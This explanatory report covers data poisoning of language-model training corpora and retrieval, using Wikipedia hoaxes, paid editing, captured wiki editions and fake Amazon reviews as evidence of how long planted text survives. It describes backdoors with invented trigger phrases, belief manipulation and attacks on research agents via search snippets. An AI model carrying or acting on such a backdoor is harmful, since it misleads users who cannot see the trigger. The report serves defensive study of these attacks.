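# What the manipulation of wikis, reviews and search results shows about poisoning AI training data

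## How web text becomes training data and how it can be poisoned

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words, much of it copied from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to get text into a corpus. Data poisoning means planting text in a corpus to change how a model trained on it behaves.

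Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders have little direct evidence of how often people try to poison it or succeed. The public record is much longer for wikis, review sites and search engines, where spammers, marketers and governments have planted text for two decades while volunteers and engineers have tried to remove it. How far that record applies to AI depends on how developers turn web pages into training data.

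### From a web page to a trained model

A page on a small gardening site might contain an article on pruning roses, a menu, some advertisements and a dozen reader comments. The owner decides what appears there, but strangers can add to it through an open comment form.

The page enters the pipeline when it is copied by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit releases in periodic crawls. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected in two weeks. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally takes only a random subset of a site's pages, so one crawl may include the rose page and the next may miss it.

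Links affect a site's chance of being crawled, because Common Crawl uses a score called harmonic centrality to decide which addresses to fetch first. A site's score is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links between the two, so a site a few clicks from much of the web scores high. Search spammers have long inflated an older score, PageRank, by building farms of pages that link to one another. Common Crawl's statistics page describes harmonic centrality as harder to manipulate. Common Crawl also notes that search ranking professionals have begun to take an interest in both scores, so that resistance to manipulation may yet be seriously tested.

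A site's owner can also refuse crawlers by using a file named robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site they should not visit. Common Crawl's crawler follows it. OpenAI and Anthropic let owners block their training crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, in the same way. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also recognised a general "no AI training" signal. A block on ClaudeBot applies to a site's future material, but not to pages already collected.

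A crawler saves a page's code, which the developer's software has to turn into plain text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of open models, gives the fullest public account of this and the later steps. The institute's extraction tool discards formatting and keeps the readable text. Whether that text includes other people's contributions depends on how the site delivers them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that comments are generally in the page's own code, where an extractor can reach them. Automated advertisements load only when a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. The rose page therefore loses its advertisements but may well keep its comments. After extraction, nothing in the text shows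 which sentences the owner wrote and which a stranger added.

Most documents go no further. These are the counts that Ettinger and colleagues give for web text:

| Point in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
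| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampled for the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The first filters are crude rules that reject addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that are very short or very long, and text full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier then predicts each document's language, and an English-only corpus drops documents that score too low for English. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, reports that only about 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl passed an earlier pipeline's English threshold.

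Olmo 3's data pipeline removes duplicates in three passes. The first deletes exact copies of documents. The second groups nearly identical documents and keeps the most recently crawled one in each group. The third cuts long passages that recur across the collection, mostly headers, footers and other boilerplate. If a campaign pastes one article onto a thousand sites, these passes will remove many of the copies, but they will not remove many of a thousand different articles with the same message, because they compare only wording.

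A quality classifier then scores what remains. The Olmo 3 developers trained theirs to distinguish clear explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text. It scores a document by how closely it resembles the first group, so a false claim in clear explanatory prose can score well. The developers sorted the documents by topic and score, drew more heavily from the higher-scoring tiers, and repeated some high-scoring documents, so a planted page that scores well could appear in training more than once. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About 76% came from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

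Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, runs the model through this mix. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* stresses that a model consists of these weights and does not hold a library of the pages it was trained on. This makes the rose page hard to remove later, since there is no entry to look up and delete.

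Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into one using a smaller, selected set of data: sample conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with checkable solutions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this data as usually private and safe, unlike the open web. That is broadly right, but OpenAI lists information from its users among its sources, so outsiders are not completely excluded. Clean post-training also doesn't guarantee a clean model, since a hidden behaviour that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived it.

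Control over the page passes from the site owner to the crawler's operator and then to the model developer. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker has little or no direct control over any of the three. An attacker can only publish text in many places and hope that some of it reaches the training data.

### Three aims of poisoning

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose someone publishes several hundred technical notes in which the invented phrase "copper heron nine" always precedes advice to switch off a firewall. A model that has learned this pattern answers security questions sensibly until a user's text contains the phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem because they do not contain the trigger. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*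 (2026) treats preserved accuracy on inputs without the trigger as part of what distinguishes backdoors from cruder poisoning.

Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim, a product or a party whenever the subject comes up, without needing a trigger. Suppose a fertiliser company called Rosamund posts comments across gardening sites saying that its product cures black spot on roses. If the comments work, a model trained two years later recommends Rosamund to everyone who asks about black spot. The developer may never notice, because the answer looks like ordinary gardening advice.

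The third aim is general damage, where the attacker wants to make the model worse and does not much care how. Someone might fill thousands of pages with arithmetic exercises that have wrong answers, hoping that future models will calculate badly. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a project with this aim that offers website owners faulty code to feed to crawlers.

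Researchers classify these attacks differently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, count belief manipulation as a backdoor attack, while Graf and colleagues test it without a trigger. The "denial-of-service" attack that Anthropic tested with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute was a backdoor rather than general damage, because the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise. The widely quoted finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model refers to this attack.

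That number probably doesn't hold for the fertiliser. A phrase that occurs nowhere else on the web has no opposing text in the corpus, but a claim about black spot competes with everything gardeners have written about it. The claim will therefore probably need more planted text, at least where the subject is well covered.

### Poisoning a corpus and manipulating retrieval

Many chatbots also search the web when they answer. In this process, called retrieval, the system fetches pages and gives their text to the model along with the user's question, and the model uses both to write an answer. Someone who plants text on those pages can change the answer even if the model is never trained on that text.

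In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied AI agents that run many searches and write a report. They found that the agents kept returning to the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia entries. The researchers then simulated an attack, without changing the live web, by adding as few as 13 words to the search snippet of one such page. When the search engine returned the altered snippet, 38–51% of the reports named the product or business that the words promoted.

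In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a Chinese network that publishes paid promotional articles on content platforms so that AI assistants will pick them up. They put shoppers' questions to nine assistants and attributed between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve to the network, depending on how strictly they defined it. China's internet regulator calls malicious marketing of this kind a form of "AI data poisoning", and Zhang and colleagues also use the word "poisoned". This usage blurs the difference between manipulating what an assistant retrieves and poisoning what a model is trained on, which matters for fixing the problem. The effect through retrieval ends if the platforms delete the articles or the assistants stop fetching them, but text that has shaped a model's weights continues to affect the model after every copy of the page is gone.

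OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text, a second crawler to build its search results and a third agent to visit pages at a user's request. Anthropic has the same three-way division, and a site owner can allow one bot and block another. However, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search when a site allows both. An article written to influence search answers could also enter a later training corpus, whether or not its author thought about training.

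### What a corpus shares with wikis, review sites and search engines

The network that Tang and colleagues mapped is a coordinated campaign, meaning manipulation by accounts or sites that act together while appearing independent. The researchers analysed 1,985 accounts and classed 466,357 of their articles as promotional. The accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, yet on Bilibili, one of the three platforms, the median account had nine followers. Each article looked ordinary on its own, and the researchers detected the coordination only by comparing accounts and finding shared titles, or several accounts promoting the same obscure brand within a day of each other.

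Sockpuppet accounts must appear independent of whoever runs them. A marketer who secretly runs fifty accounts to praise a fertiliser makes one opinion look like fifty. By contrast, a company that praises its own fertiliser under its own name is advertising, and fifty gardeners who happen to like the product are just customers. Whole websites can also pose as independent sources, as in the pro-Russian Pravda network.

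Campaigns like these developed on wikis, review sites and search engines because of three features that training corpora share. Anyone can edit an article, post a review or put up a page. Software does most of the sorting, by ranking pages, scoring reviews or filtering documents, and a campaign can tailor its text to that software. People check only a small part of what comes in, and they can check almost none of a corpus as large as Olmo 3's, which has 252.6 billion documents.

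Planted text is harder to deal with in training data than on a wiki, for two reasons. Some of a wiki's readers notice a false sentence and remove it or complain. Nobody reads a corpus in that way, and Graf and colleagues observe that its filters screen for poor quality and were never built to catch planted text. A trained model is also harder to correct than a page. Ettinger and colleagues took their Wikipedia text from a copy with a cutoff of March 2023. A false sentence in that copy could influence a model released in 2025 even if a volunteer deleted it from Wikipedia the next day, and Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may mean training it again from scratch.

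Two other differences favour the defender. A search spammer can look up a page's rank, adjust the page and look again. Someone who plants text for a corpus may wait a year or more for the model, and even then cannot easily tell which pages got in, though attackers can test their text against any filters that developers publish. Anthropic also argues that the defender benefits from moving second. The attacker has to commit to the planted text first, so the defender already has that text when inspecting the corpus and the model, but this helps only developers who carry out those inspections.

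Anyone assessing or protecting a corpus therefore faces five questions. The first three concern steps that planted text must get through in sequence, so a low chance of getting through one can offset a high chance of getting through another.

1. Does planted text survive on the site until a crawler copies it?
2. Does the copy get through extraction, filtering and the removal of duplicates?
3. Does it change the model, and does the change outlast post-training?
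4. Can anyone find it, either in the corpus or in the model's answers?
5. Can the developer stop it without throwing away too much honest text, such as the other eleven comments on the rose page?

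## How long planted text survives on wikis

Wikipedia keeps a public history of its articles, which makes it a good place to measure how long planted text lasts. Each saved version, called a revision, is stored with the time and the username or IP address of whoever made it. An editor who rejects a change usually reverts it, which means restoring an earlier revision. The survival time of a false sentence is the time between the revision that added it and the one that removed it.

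Suppose Rosamund's marketer adds a claim about the fertiliser to the article on black spot at noon on 3 March, and a volunteer reverts it at noon on 9 March. The claim survives for six days, and any snapshot (a copy of the whole site at one time) taken during that period will include it.

The edit history has gaps, however, because deleting an article also removes its history from public view. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) used database files that covered only pages that still existed when Wikipedia produced them, so hoax articles that editors had already deleted were missing. Planted text that nobody has noticed has no removal date, so any study of removed text leaves it out. A revert also shows only that some editor wanted the text gone. That editor is usually right, but on Croatian Wikipedia a group of administrators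 spent years reverting people who objected to false history.

### Hoax articles on English Wikipedia

In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) used non-public data to study 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Each was entirely about something invented, such as a language supposedly spoken on Balboa Island in California.

A new article first goes through patrol, a check by trusted volunteers that English Wikipedia introduced in November 2007. The patroller either marks the article as legitimate or adds a notice flagging it as a suspected hoax, which other editors can also do later. Editors then discuss the flagged article and either delete it or remove the notice. Kumar and colleagues measured a hoax's survival time from patrol to flagging.

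Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, but flagging then slowed sharply. The total reached 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month, and 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 90% chance of lasting another day, 50% of lasting another month and 18% of lasting another year.

This is probably because patrol is the only time someone has the job of checking the article. After that, discovery depends on a reader doubting the article and reporting it. A large readership helps only a little. Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and 24 hoaxes got more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them.

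Kumar and colleagues also studied the 301 hoaxes they counted as successful, meaning those that lasted at least a month and drew at least five views a day. These had a median length of 134 words, against 71 for legitimate articles created on the same days. They also looked more like normal Wikipedia articles than the failed hoaxes did. The median successful hoax had eleven links to other articles, while a typical failed one had none. Many successful hoaxers had apparently also planted mentions of their invented subject elsewhere on Wikipedia shortly before creating the article. In 24% of cases, the first mention elsewhere was less than an hour older than the hoax, compared with under 5% for legitimate articles.

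Appearance also misled ordinary readers. The researchers showed participants pairs of articles, one of them a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, but the hoax was often the longer article.

All these hoaxes are older than today's chatbots. Length, links and tidy formatting used to take a hoaxer some effort, but a language model now supplies them in seconds, so they should be less useful to patrollers than they were in 2016. An account's history takes longer to fake. About 60% of failed hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 25% of successful hoaxes and 3% of legitimate articles.

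The sample leaves out hoaxes that nobody had found, which matters for poisoning because some of them were old. When the researchers ran a classifier over Wikipedia's history, it flagged an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur that had survived for six years and eleven months. Adding such cases would raise the share of long-lived hoaxes, though nobody knows by how much.

The sample also excludes false statements inside otherwise correct articles, because Wikipedia has no label for them. One well-known example was the claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been suspected of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. A poisoner would probably prefer this kind of edit, because the page already has readers and links, and new-page patrol doesn't cover changes to it. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) cites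 early research in which volunteers repaired most vandalism within minutes. But vandalism mostly means obscenities, nonsense and blanked pages, so that finding is weak evidence of how long a plausible false sentence with a footnote would last.

### Counting hoaxes in a snapshot

Planted text matters to a model developer only if it is public when someone copies the wiki, and the survival figures give a rough idea of how often that happens. If people create hoaxes at random times and someone takes a snapshot every 30 days, a hoax that lasts six days has a 20% chance (6 in 30) of being in a snapshot, and one that lasts 30 days or more is certain to be. The share of hoaxes captured is therefore their average survival time in days divided by 30, with any survival time over 30 days counted as 30.

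Kumar and colleagues' percentages put limits on that average. The low estimate below assumes editors flagged each hoax at the start of the interval in which they caught it, and the high estimate assumes they did so at the end.

| Age of the hoax | Length of interval (days) | Share still unflagged, start to end | Low estimate (days) | High estimate (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 0.04 | 100% to 10% | 0.004 | 0.04 |
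| 1 hour to 1 day | 0.96 | 10% to 8% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1 day to 1 week | 6 | 8% to 6% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 1 week to 30 days | 23 | 6% to 4% | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| Total | 30 | | 1.36 | 2.00 |

Dividing the totals by 30 gives 4.5% and 6.7%, so roughly 1,000 to 1,400 of the 21,218 hoaxes would have appeared in at least one monthly snapshot.

The estimate depends on hoaxers ignoring the snapshot date, which is a reasonable assumption for pranksters. Elebiary and Ciampaglia found that hoaxes tend to follow a rise in traffic to related articles, so their timing isn't strictly random, but there is no obvious reason for public interest in a subject to track Wikipedia's copying schedule. Someone who knows the date and edits just before it would do far better than 6.7%.

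The sum also counts only the time between patrol and flagging, although the article is public before and after. The wait for patrol is usually short, since volunteers patrol 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. The wait for deletion matters more. Editors delete 88% of flagged hoaxes within a day of flagging, 95% within a week and 99% within a month. Applying the same method to those figures adds between 2 and 10 percentage points, a wide range because most deletions happen at an unknown point in the first day. However, pages awaiting deletion carry a hoax notice, so a developer can find and drop them.

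Long-lived hoaxes make up a larger share of a single snapshot than of all the hoaxes people create. Suppose hoaxers add ten articles a day. On the high estimate above, a snapshot then contains at most 20 hoaxes less than a month old (ten a day times 2.00 days). Since at least 1% of hoaxes last a year, it also contains at least 33 that are between a month and a year old (ten a day times 335 days times 1%), plus any older ones. More than 60% of the hoaxes a developer copies have therefore already survived for a month, even though moderators deal with nearly all hoaxes quickly. A developer who left out all text less than a month old would remove less than 40% of the hoaxes.

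### Paid editing

A company that plants text on a wiki wants its preferred wording to stay. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, reported on a network of 26 sockpuppets linked to the public relations firm Portland Communications. The accounts were active for almost a decade. Wikipedia's editors blocked the first of them in 2020 and banned the network in 2024.

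That survival curve is very different from the one for hoaxes, and the kind of text probably explains much of the difference. A hoax article is false from its title onwards, and one search can expose it. A paid editor can add a true but flattering fact, move a scandal further down the page or replace a critical source with a milder one. Editors can argue about each of these changes, but a patroller couldn't flag any of them as a hoax. Rosamund's marketer would do better to add a sentence on "recent trials" to an existing article about rose diseases than to create one about a miracle cure.

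Larger operations have left more evidence. Wiki-PR, a Texas consulting firm founded in 2010, sold Wikipedia editing to companies. Volunteers began investigating a group of suspicious accounts in 2012, and by late 2013 Wikipedia had blocked more than 250 of them. The firm had supported its articles with citations to websites that accept contributions from anyone, and its repeated use of the same sites helped investigators find the other articles it had worked on.

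In 2015, volunteers uncovered a second large network, which they called Orangemoody after the first account they found. *Wikipedia blocks accounts linked to paid edits* (2015) reports that the volunteers identified 381 accounts after weeks of investigation and thought some of the methods might amount to extortion. The operators looked for businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected, then asked them for money to publish and protect an article. TechCentral.ie's *Wikipedia blocks 381 user accounts for dishonest editing* (2015) reports that editors deleted 210 articles, which they traced to one coordinated group because the edits were so similar.

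The 26 accounts linked to Portland lasted much longer than Wiki-PR's hundreds, which lasted three years at most. A small network is plausibly harder to find, because investigators have fewer accounts to compare and fewer repeated habits to notice. But three cases are too few to establish this, and all three networks were caught. For a corpus, the number of accounts matters less than how long their text stays up, and a sentence that stays up for several years will be in every monthly snapshot from that period.

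### False history on Croatian and Chinese Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each largely governs itself. Each edition's volunteers write their own rules and choose their own administrators, who can block accounts and delete pages. If a campaign gains control of those positions, the administrators start to protect the planted text.

In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that operates Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment of Croatian Wikipedia. The assessment concluded that one group had effective control of the edition from 2011 to 2020, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". It downplayed the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled a Nazi puppet state in Croatia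 during the Second World War.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) gives the article on the Jasenovac camp as an example. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known Holocaust deniers the same weight as the work of historians. When other editors objected, the administrators reverted their changes and blocked or banned them.

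Outsiders had years of warning. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the Signpost, dates the first complaints from editors to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. Volunteers from across Wikipedia's editions did not ban the leading administrator, who used the name Kubura, until November 2020. One participant in that decision said that he had run an "army of socks", meaning extra accounts controlled by one person. The Wikimedia Foundation's head of trust and safety admitted that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks", especially the risk of splitting one language community into several editions.

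Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but each language has its own Wikipedia edition, alongside a shared Serbo-Croatian one. The assessment argued that this let editors sort themselves by political outlook, so the Croatian edition lost the people who would have disagreed. It recommended that the editions choose their administrators jointly and consider merging, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

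Kharazian and colleagues note that the split alone can't explain the capture, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions seem to have escaped it. Size doesn't explain it either. Croatian Wikipedia averaged 181 active editors a month after 2016, fewer than the Serbian edition's 318 but four times the Bosnian edition's 44. After interviewing people in the Croatian and Serbian communities and in Wikipedia's wider organisation, the researchers concluded that three conditions together explained the capture. The edition was a valuable target, its early leaders admitted few newcomers to positions of power, and the community relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by comparing two communities after the event, and nobody has tested it on other editions.

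On a captured edition like the Croatian one, the oldest and most stable text may be planted, and the reverted edits may have been accurate. Text that has stood for years normally deserves more trust than recent text, but someone assembling a multilingual corpus can't rely on that for a captured edition.

The Zhemao hoaxes on Chinese Wikipedia lasted for years without any such control. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes how an editor known as Zhemao wrote several million words of invented history. She created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more, using at least four accounts and vouching for each from the others. She claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history. In an apology, she wrote that she was a housewife with a high-school education and had invented most of the entries to fill gaps left by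 her first few.

A fantasy novelist called Yifan discovered the hoaxes in 2022 while reading about a great medieval silver mine at Kashin that had never existed. The Russian versions of the articles were shorter or did not exist, and a footnote on medieval mining led to a paper about automated mining in the 21st century. Chinese Wikipedia is a sizable edition, but probably few of its editors could check a Russian source on medieval Tver, and a footnoted article by a supposed specialist gave them no obvious reason to try.

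It is unclear how long the articles lasted. Sixth Tone traces the false edits back to 2010, while Elebiary and Ciampaglia date the 206 articles to between 2019 and 2022. On the second account, many of them stood for three years or less, which is still long enough to appear in dozens of monthly snapshots. Editors deleted most of the articles within weeks of the discovery, but they warned in a notice that the false information might already have spread to other platforms. Translators had already carried one of her most admired articles into the English, Arabic and Russian editions of Wikipedia.

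Comparing language editions would have exposed both the Jasenovac and silver mine articles. This check works best when the editions have different editors who use different sources, and it fails when one article is a translation of the other.

### What moderation catches and what it costs

New-page patrol has the best figures for speed, but patrollers missed about one in six hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues count 12,901 that the patroller flagged and 2,692 that the patroller let through. The 90% flagged within an hour overstates patrollers' accuracy because it includes some hoaxes that other editors flagged soon after a patroller had approved the page.

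Mistakes in flagging hoaxes harm honest newcomers. Editors wrongly flagged 960 genuine articles and later cleared them, about one for every 22 real hoaxes. This count is a minimum because it leaves out any genuine articles that editors deleted by mistake. Editors apparently mistook inexperience for deceit, since the wrongly flagged articles had few links and little formatting, and a quarter of them came from accounts less than an hour old.

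It is harder to tell how many hoaxes patrol prevents. Most of the 190 well-known hoaxes that Elebiary and Ciampaglia examined date from 2005 to 2007, and the number fell from 2008 onward, just after patrol began. But editing on English Wikipedia as a whole peaked at about the same time, so patrol may explain only part of the decline.

Programs such as ClueBot NG remove cruder material by scanning new edits and undoing those that look like vandalism, often before a person sees them. Elebiary and Ciampaglia call these tools crucial to keeping articles clean but do not quantify the effect. The tools probably do little against the texts that last longest, because a false statement written in an encyclopaedic style has few of the features of obvious vandalism.

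Page protection restricts editing of an article to accounts with certain privileges, which often require some age and a record of edits. It keeps out casual vandals, but also honest newcomers with corrections to make. A paid editor who prepares accounts months in advance can meet the requirement. On a captured edition, the administrators who decide which pages to protect may be the people planting the text.

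Sockpuppet investigations are slow, but they can undo years of manipulation at once. A few trusted volunteers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, and they use these and the accounts' editing habits to connect a network. They can then review everything the network wrote, as they did with Orangemoody and Zhemao. A developer can check an old snapshot in a similar way, because the history of each surviving article shows which account added which words. It makes sense to start with text from accounts that Wikipedia later banned.

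The investigations take weeks of skilled volunteer time, and blocked operators can come back. Former employees of a second firm run by Wiki-PR's founders have said it kept editing clients' articles after the ban.

The most careful measurements are of review before publication. Tran and colleagues studied a system called FlaggedRevs in 17 language editions, including German, Russian, Arabic and Turkish. It holds back edits by new accounts and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. Tran and colleagues compared the 12 months before each edition introduced the system with the 12 months after. For each outcome, they fitted a trend to both periods and estimated the sudden change at the introduction.

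The table gives these changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much an edition's monthly count normally varied. "Rejected" edits are those that editors later reverted.

| Outcome | People without accounts | First-time accounts | Returning accounts | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
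| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

Visible bad edits fell by a large and statistically clear amount for everyone except returning account holders, most of whose edits did not need approval. This fall is largely built into the system, since an edit that needs approval stays hidden until it is approved. The number of bad edits submitted changed much less, so the system hides poor contributions but does little to discourage them.

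The researchers had mainly feared that the system would drive contributors away. Edits by people without accounts did fall. Tran and colleagues write that this drop is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, but the p-value in their table (0.003) is below their corrected threshold (0.00625). The effect on newcomers with accounts was small. Their model predicts that before the system was introduced, 67% of newcomers whose first edits were rejected would come back to edit again, and the system lowered that rate by 2%. The study could easily have missed moderate effects, because it was likely to detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

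The demand on reviewers' time is a larger problem. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with the right to review, and an edit by someone without an account waited a median of two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations of the review system in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time it needed. If AI tools let people submit edits faster than volunteers can read them, more editions could end up with delays like Russian Wikipedia's, and hurried reviewers are likely to check less.

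Even with enough reviewers, the system is much better at catching vandalism than at catching a patient campaign. Reviewers look for damage and obvious mistakes, and they may well approve a fluent false claim with a credible footnote. Accounts can also become exempt from review. German Wikipedia automatically trusts an account after 300 edits if at least 30 of them include a comment, and a paid editor can reach that total with harmless corrections.

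A model developer also has to copy the approved version to benefit from the review. A crawler that visits the public page normally receives that version. Wikipedia's downloadable database, however, lists every revision, approved or not. Tran and colleagues had to use a separate file to identify the approved ones. A developer who takes the latest revision from the database without checking that file may copy an edit that no reader has seen yet.

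## What fake reviews cost and how long they last

Companies rarely disclose what they pay for wiki edits, but Amazon sellers advertise for fake reviews in large online groups. Researchers can therefore read the offers, work out what a review costs, and follow what happens to the product afterwards.

### How sellers buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracked the Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in 2020. It found about 23 such groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new review requests. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but they quickly reappeared.

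A seller posts a photo of a product with words such as "need reviews". An interested member sends a private message, and the seller replies with search terms instead of a link, because a link could help Amazon detect the scheme. The member finds the product on Amazon, pays the full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review. The seller then refunds the money through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid the reviewer cash, $6.24 on average.

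The result looks like an ordinary customer's review because it comes from a real reviewer and a real purchase. Sellers recruit only people in the United States who have already reviewed other products. Amazon has a record of the sale, so it labels the review a "Verified Purchase". Sellers also encourage long, detailed text with photos, though many reviewers have never opened the box. Hollenbeck explains in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that fakes are hard to recognise because their writers have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter.

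The seller gets most of the refund back as income from the sale, so it is a smaller expense than it looks. Suppose Rosamund, the fertiliser company, sells a $25 bag that costs $15 to make. The table uses He and colleagues' rates for sales tax (6.56%), PayPal's fee (2.9%) and the lower of Amazon's two usual commissions (8%).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refund to the reviewer, including tax and PayPal's fee | $27.37 |
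| Less the sale price that Amazon passes on after commission | −$23.00 |
| Cost of making the bag | $15.00 |
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 |

An ordinary sale earns Rosamund $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. For any seller who offers no cash on top of the refund, the break-even number of extra sales is

(1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c)

where λ is the share of the price left after production costs, τ is the tax rate, F is PayPal's fee and c is Amazon's commission. The price itself cancels out. If the bag cost $20 to make, λ would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and Rosamund would need 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore the best bargain for sellers whose goods are cheap to make for their price, which often means poor goods.

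### What the reviews achieve

To find sellers who were buying fake reviews, research assistants picked posts from the groups roughly at random between October 2019 and June 2020, and used the sellers' search terms to identify the products. He and colleagues then collected reviews of these products, about 1,500 in all, every day and their sales ranks twice a week.

After recruiting began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The improvement in ratings mostly faded within a month, and sales fell once recruiting stopped. But two months after it stopped, the products' better positions in Amazon's search results had barely slipped.

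Sellers often cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so these figures alone don't prove that the reviews raised sales. Better evidence comes from mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers at about that time and gained few or no reviews from it. The researchers compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had recruited at other times. The sales rank number, where 1 is the best seller, rose by about 22% for the 74 products and fell by about 16% for the others. The reviews therefore made the other products' rank number about 31% lower than it would have been without them. The paper reports a 45.5% reduction, but 45.5% is how much higher the number would have been without the reviews.

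After the fake review campaigns ended, average ratings fell below their starting level. Among products on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings two months after the campaign had one star. Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless if the makers of good products buy most of them, as may happen with advertising, but these ratings suggest that this condition was not met. A model that learned from the paid reviews would probably learn something false about the products.

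### How long the reviews stay up

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers He and colleagues had seen recruiting fake reviewers. The deleted reviews had been up for a median of 53 days and a mean of more than 100. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so most sellers had finished long before the deletions.

Wikipedia's editors, by comparison, flagged 90% of known hoaxes within an hour of patrol. The difference probably depends on how easily a stranger can check the claim, since anyone can look up whether an island has its own language but not whether a particular customer's vacuum cleaner worked.

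The delay greatly raises the chance that a fake is public when someone copies the site. Since half of the deleted reviews lasted at least 53 days, at least half would have been public during at least one monthly snapshot. The same calculation for Wikipedia's hoaxes gave 4.5% to 6.7%. A crawler can still miss a public review, because it may skip the product or save only the few reviews on the product's main page.

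The 43% is a share of all reviews on the products, including honest ones, because the researchers knew which products were buying reviews but not which reviews they had bought. It therefore does not measure how often Amazon catches fakes. It also leaves out fakes that Amazon blocked before publication and any that it deleted after the study ended.

### Counting removals and observing buyers

Review sites publish much larger numbers. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that Trustpilot judged more than one in ten of the reviews it received last year to be fake. But a count of removals can't show how many fakes the site missed. Suppose two sites each receive 100 reviews and correctly remove ten fakes. If the first received 12 fakes and the second received 40, the first missed two and the second missed 30, yet both can report removing one review in ten.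 A rising count could mean more fraud, better detection or more genuine reviews removed by mistake.

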